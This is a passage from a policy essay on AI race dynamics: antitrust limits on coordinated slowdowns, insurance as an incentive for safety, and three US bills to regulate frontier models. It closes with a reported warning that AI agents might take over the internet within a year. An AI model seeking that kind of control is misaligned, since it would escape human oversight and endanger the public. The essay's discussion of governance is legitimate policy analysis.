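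Altman was probably right about the specific promise he and Amodei had made, because each company can admit outside evaluators without limiting what it sells. The subscribers may also struggle to prove an agreement to slow down, since none of the companies' four leaders named a pace or a model he would delay, and courts don't treat similar behaviour alone as an agreement. The several weeks of private work could be a greater legal risk, depending on what the companies discussed. But Altman's view doesn't cover Amodei's proposal that companies agree on limits to progress, which comes much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids.

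The lawsuit also shows how competition law can stop restraint from spreading. In an assurance game, restraint spreads more easily when one developer says publicly what it will do and another promises to match it. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as an acceptance. A cautious lawyer might now advise a developer to say nothing about its rivals, or to keep its own restraint quiet, which would leave competitors with no example to follow.

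The prospects for a waiver looked poor. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the competition agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says the companies are seeking a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown, much more than the narrow waiver Amodei had proposed. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

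Nearly all the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a special congressional exemption, but many wanted guidance from the competition agencies. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

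Felstead discusses two narrower changes. Congress could amend the 1993 law to allow pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. It could also copy a 2015 exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats. An exemption for sharing information would clearly protect A if it warned B of a danger, but might not protect an agreement between them to stop. Even if the law allowed such an agreement, B would need a reason to sign it and keep to it.

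### Insurance that makes carelessness expensive

Insurance could make developers more careful without any agreement between them. An insurer that has to pay for accidents can charge careless customers more, inspect their work or refuse to cover them. If every developer needs insurance, the insurer's conditions become a common standard.

Unless it has to carry insurance, a developer has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the company can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. A precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $1 billion a year but save the company only $0.25 billion, so the company would refuse to pay $0.6 billion a year for it. If the company had to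 insure against the full $200 billion, and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the precaution would cut its premium by $1 billion a year and be worth buying.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged compliance on paper rather than real safety. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks the market is unlikely to solve these problems on its own. He proposes that the law require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Under his proposal, developers could not insure themselves through subsidiaries instead.

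With a shared insurer, A's failed test could also raise B's premium. This addresses free-riding in which a developer ignores the danger it creates for others, but it leaves the prize for winning the race, so B could pay the higher premium and carry on. In Gan's main case, making each laboratory count the whole danger instead of a third of it would lower its hurdle for accepting a month's delay from 8.25% to 2.75%. That is still eleven times the hurdle under a common rule, and nearly all of the difference comes from competition for the prize.

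Insurance also depends on whether courts hold developers responsible for the harm and whether insurers can estimate the chance of something that has never happened. It could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe if no insurer were left to pay them.

### The bills before Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had made three major proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and that none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how much they would change B's decision.

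Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could stop B from profiting from a particular dangerous model, but B would find it harder to know in advance what it or a rival had to do. Developers had already faced some of this uncertainty in June 2026, when the government withdrew Fable 5 but left comparable models on sale.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This would largely remove the reward for releasing a dangerous model while a rival waits, because B could not sell the model until the government approved it. But requiring approval for release would not alone stop B from training the model during A's pause, using it to build the next one and being first in line for approval.

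The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, deals more directly with the race. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A limit on every American developer would remove much of what B could gain by continuing while A paused, without requiring the companies to agree among themselves. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which would give insurers more risk to price.

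All three proposals would give the government powers that the voluntary White House Accord lacks, but they would leave American developers worrying about foreign competitors that the regulator could not control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Reason reported in November that their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until the middle of 2028. But Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.
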